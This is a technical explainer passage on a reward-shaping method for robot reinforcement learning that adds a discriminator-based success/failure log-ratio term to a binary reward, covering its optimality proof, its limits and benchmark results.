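$$r_t(s,a) = r^{\text{binary}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+_t(s,a)}{w^-_t(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $w^+_t(s,a)$ is the share of successful episodes in which the robot was in state $s$ and took action $a$ at step $t$, and $w^-_t(s,a)$ is the same share for failed episodes. If a certain grasp occurs in 10 per cent of successes and 2 per cent of failures, the logarithm is about 1.6. If the shares are reversed, it is about −1.6. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight of the term.

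The added term is not a difference in potential. Nevertheless, Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the probability of success, whatever the positive values of λ and β. The proof assumes that

- the same action in the same state always has the same result, although the starting state may vary;
- the possible states and actions can be listed one by one;
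- the shares are exact counts from recorded episodes, made separately for each step.

Episodes also have a fixed length. Any combination of state, action and step that never occurred in a successful episode receives the minimum, −β. Any policy can collect the episodes.

These conditions are enough to ensure that a failing policy is never the best one when success is possible. Suppose a failing policy matches a recorded success in state and action at one or more steps. After the last matching step, it earns the minimum reward at every step. Copying the rest of the recorded episode from there would have earned at least the minimum at each step, plus 1 for success, and would have been certain to work because nothing in the task is random. If the policy never matches a recorded success, it earns the minimum throughout, while any route to success earns at least 1 more.

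The proof uses recorded episodes and excludes chance, so it is consistent with Ng and colleagues' warning about rewards without the potential-based form. On a real robot, an object may slip even if the arm exactly repeats movements that succeeded before. The arm could then collect rewards for resembling past successes without succeeding, and the best policy might depend on λ.

The working system also differs from the proof in how it compares successes and failures. It cannot count exact matches between camera images, so it trains a *discriminator*, a network that estimates whether a state and action came from a success or a failure, and uses the same one for all steps of the episode. If every successful robot has placed the cube by step 35, separate counts for each step would give the minimum reward for hovering above the mark at step 40. The shared discriminator may still treat hovering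 then as typical of success.

The system can correct this error because it adds each new episode to the training data. If hovering makes up 2 per cent of the steps in successes and 0.5 per cent in failures, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.4. After many failed episodes of hovering, it might make up 20 per cent of the steps in failures, and the logarithm falls to −2.3. In tests, learning slowed when the researchers replaced some of the failures in the discriminator's training data with successes.

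Tsao and colleagues compared the method with the binary reward alone in every experiment. Across 16 simulated LIBERO tasks and two learning algorithms, training was faster with the method and ended with success rates above 80 per cent. On three kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, success reached about 90 per cent, while training on the binary reward alone brought no improvement. With the method, a real robot arm learned to pick and place an object, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, with over 80 per cent success. Training on the binary reward alone did not improve the first two skills.

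Most of these experiments began with a pretrained policy. If a robot has never succeeded and has no demonstrations, the discriminator has no positive examples, and eVTA0 has no successes to learn a higher probability from. In two simulated tasks that the robot learned from scratch, Tsao and colleagues supplied 200 successful demonstrations as the first positive examples. The method then did much better than the binary reward, but no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards the robot for resembling the demonstrations, whether or not it succeeds.
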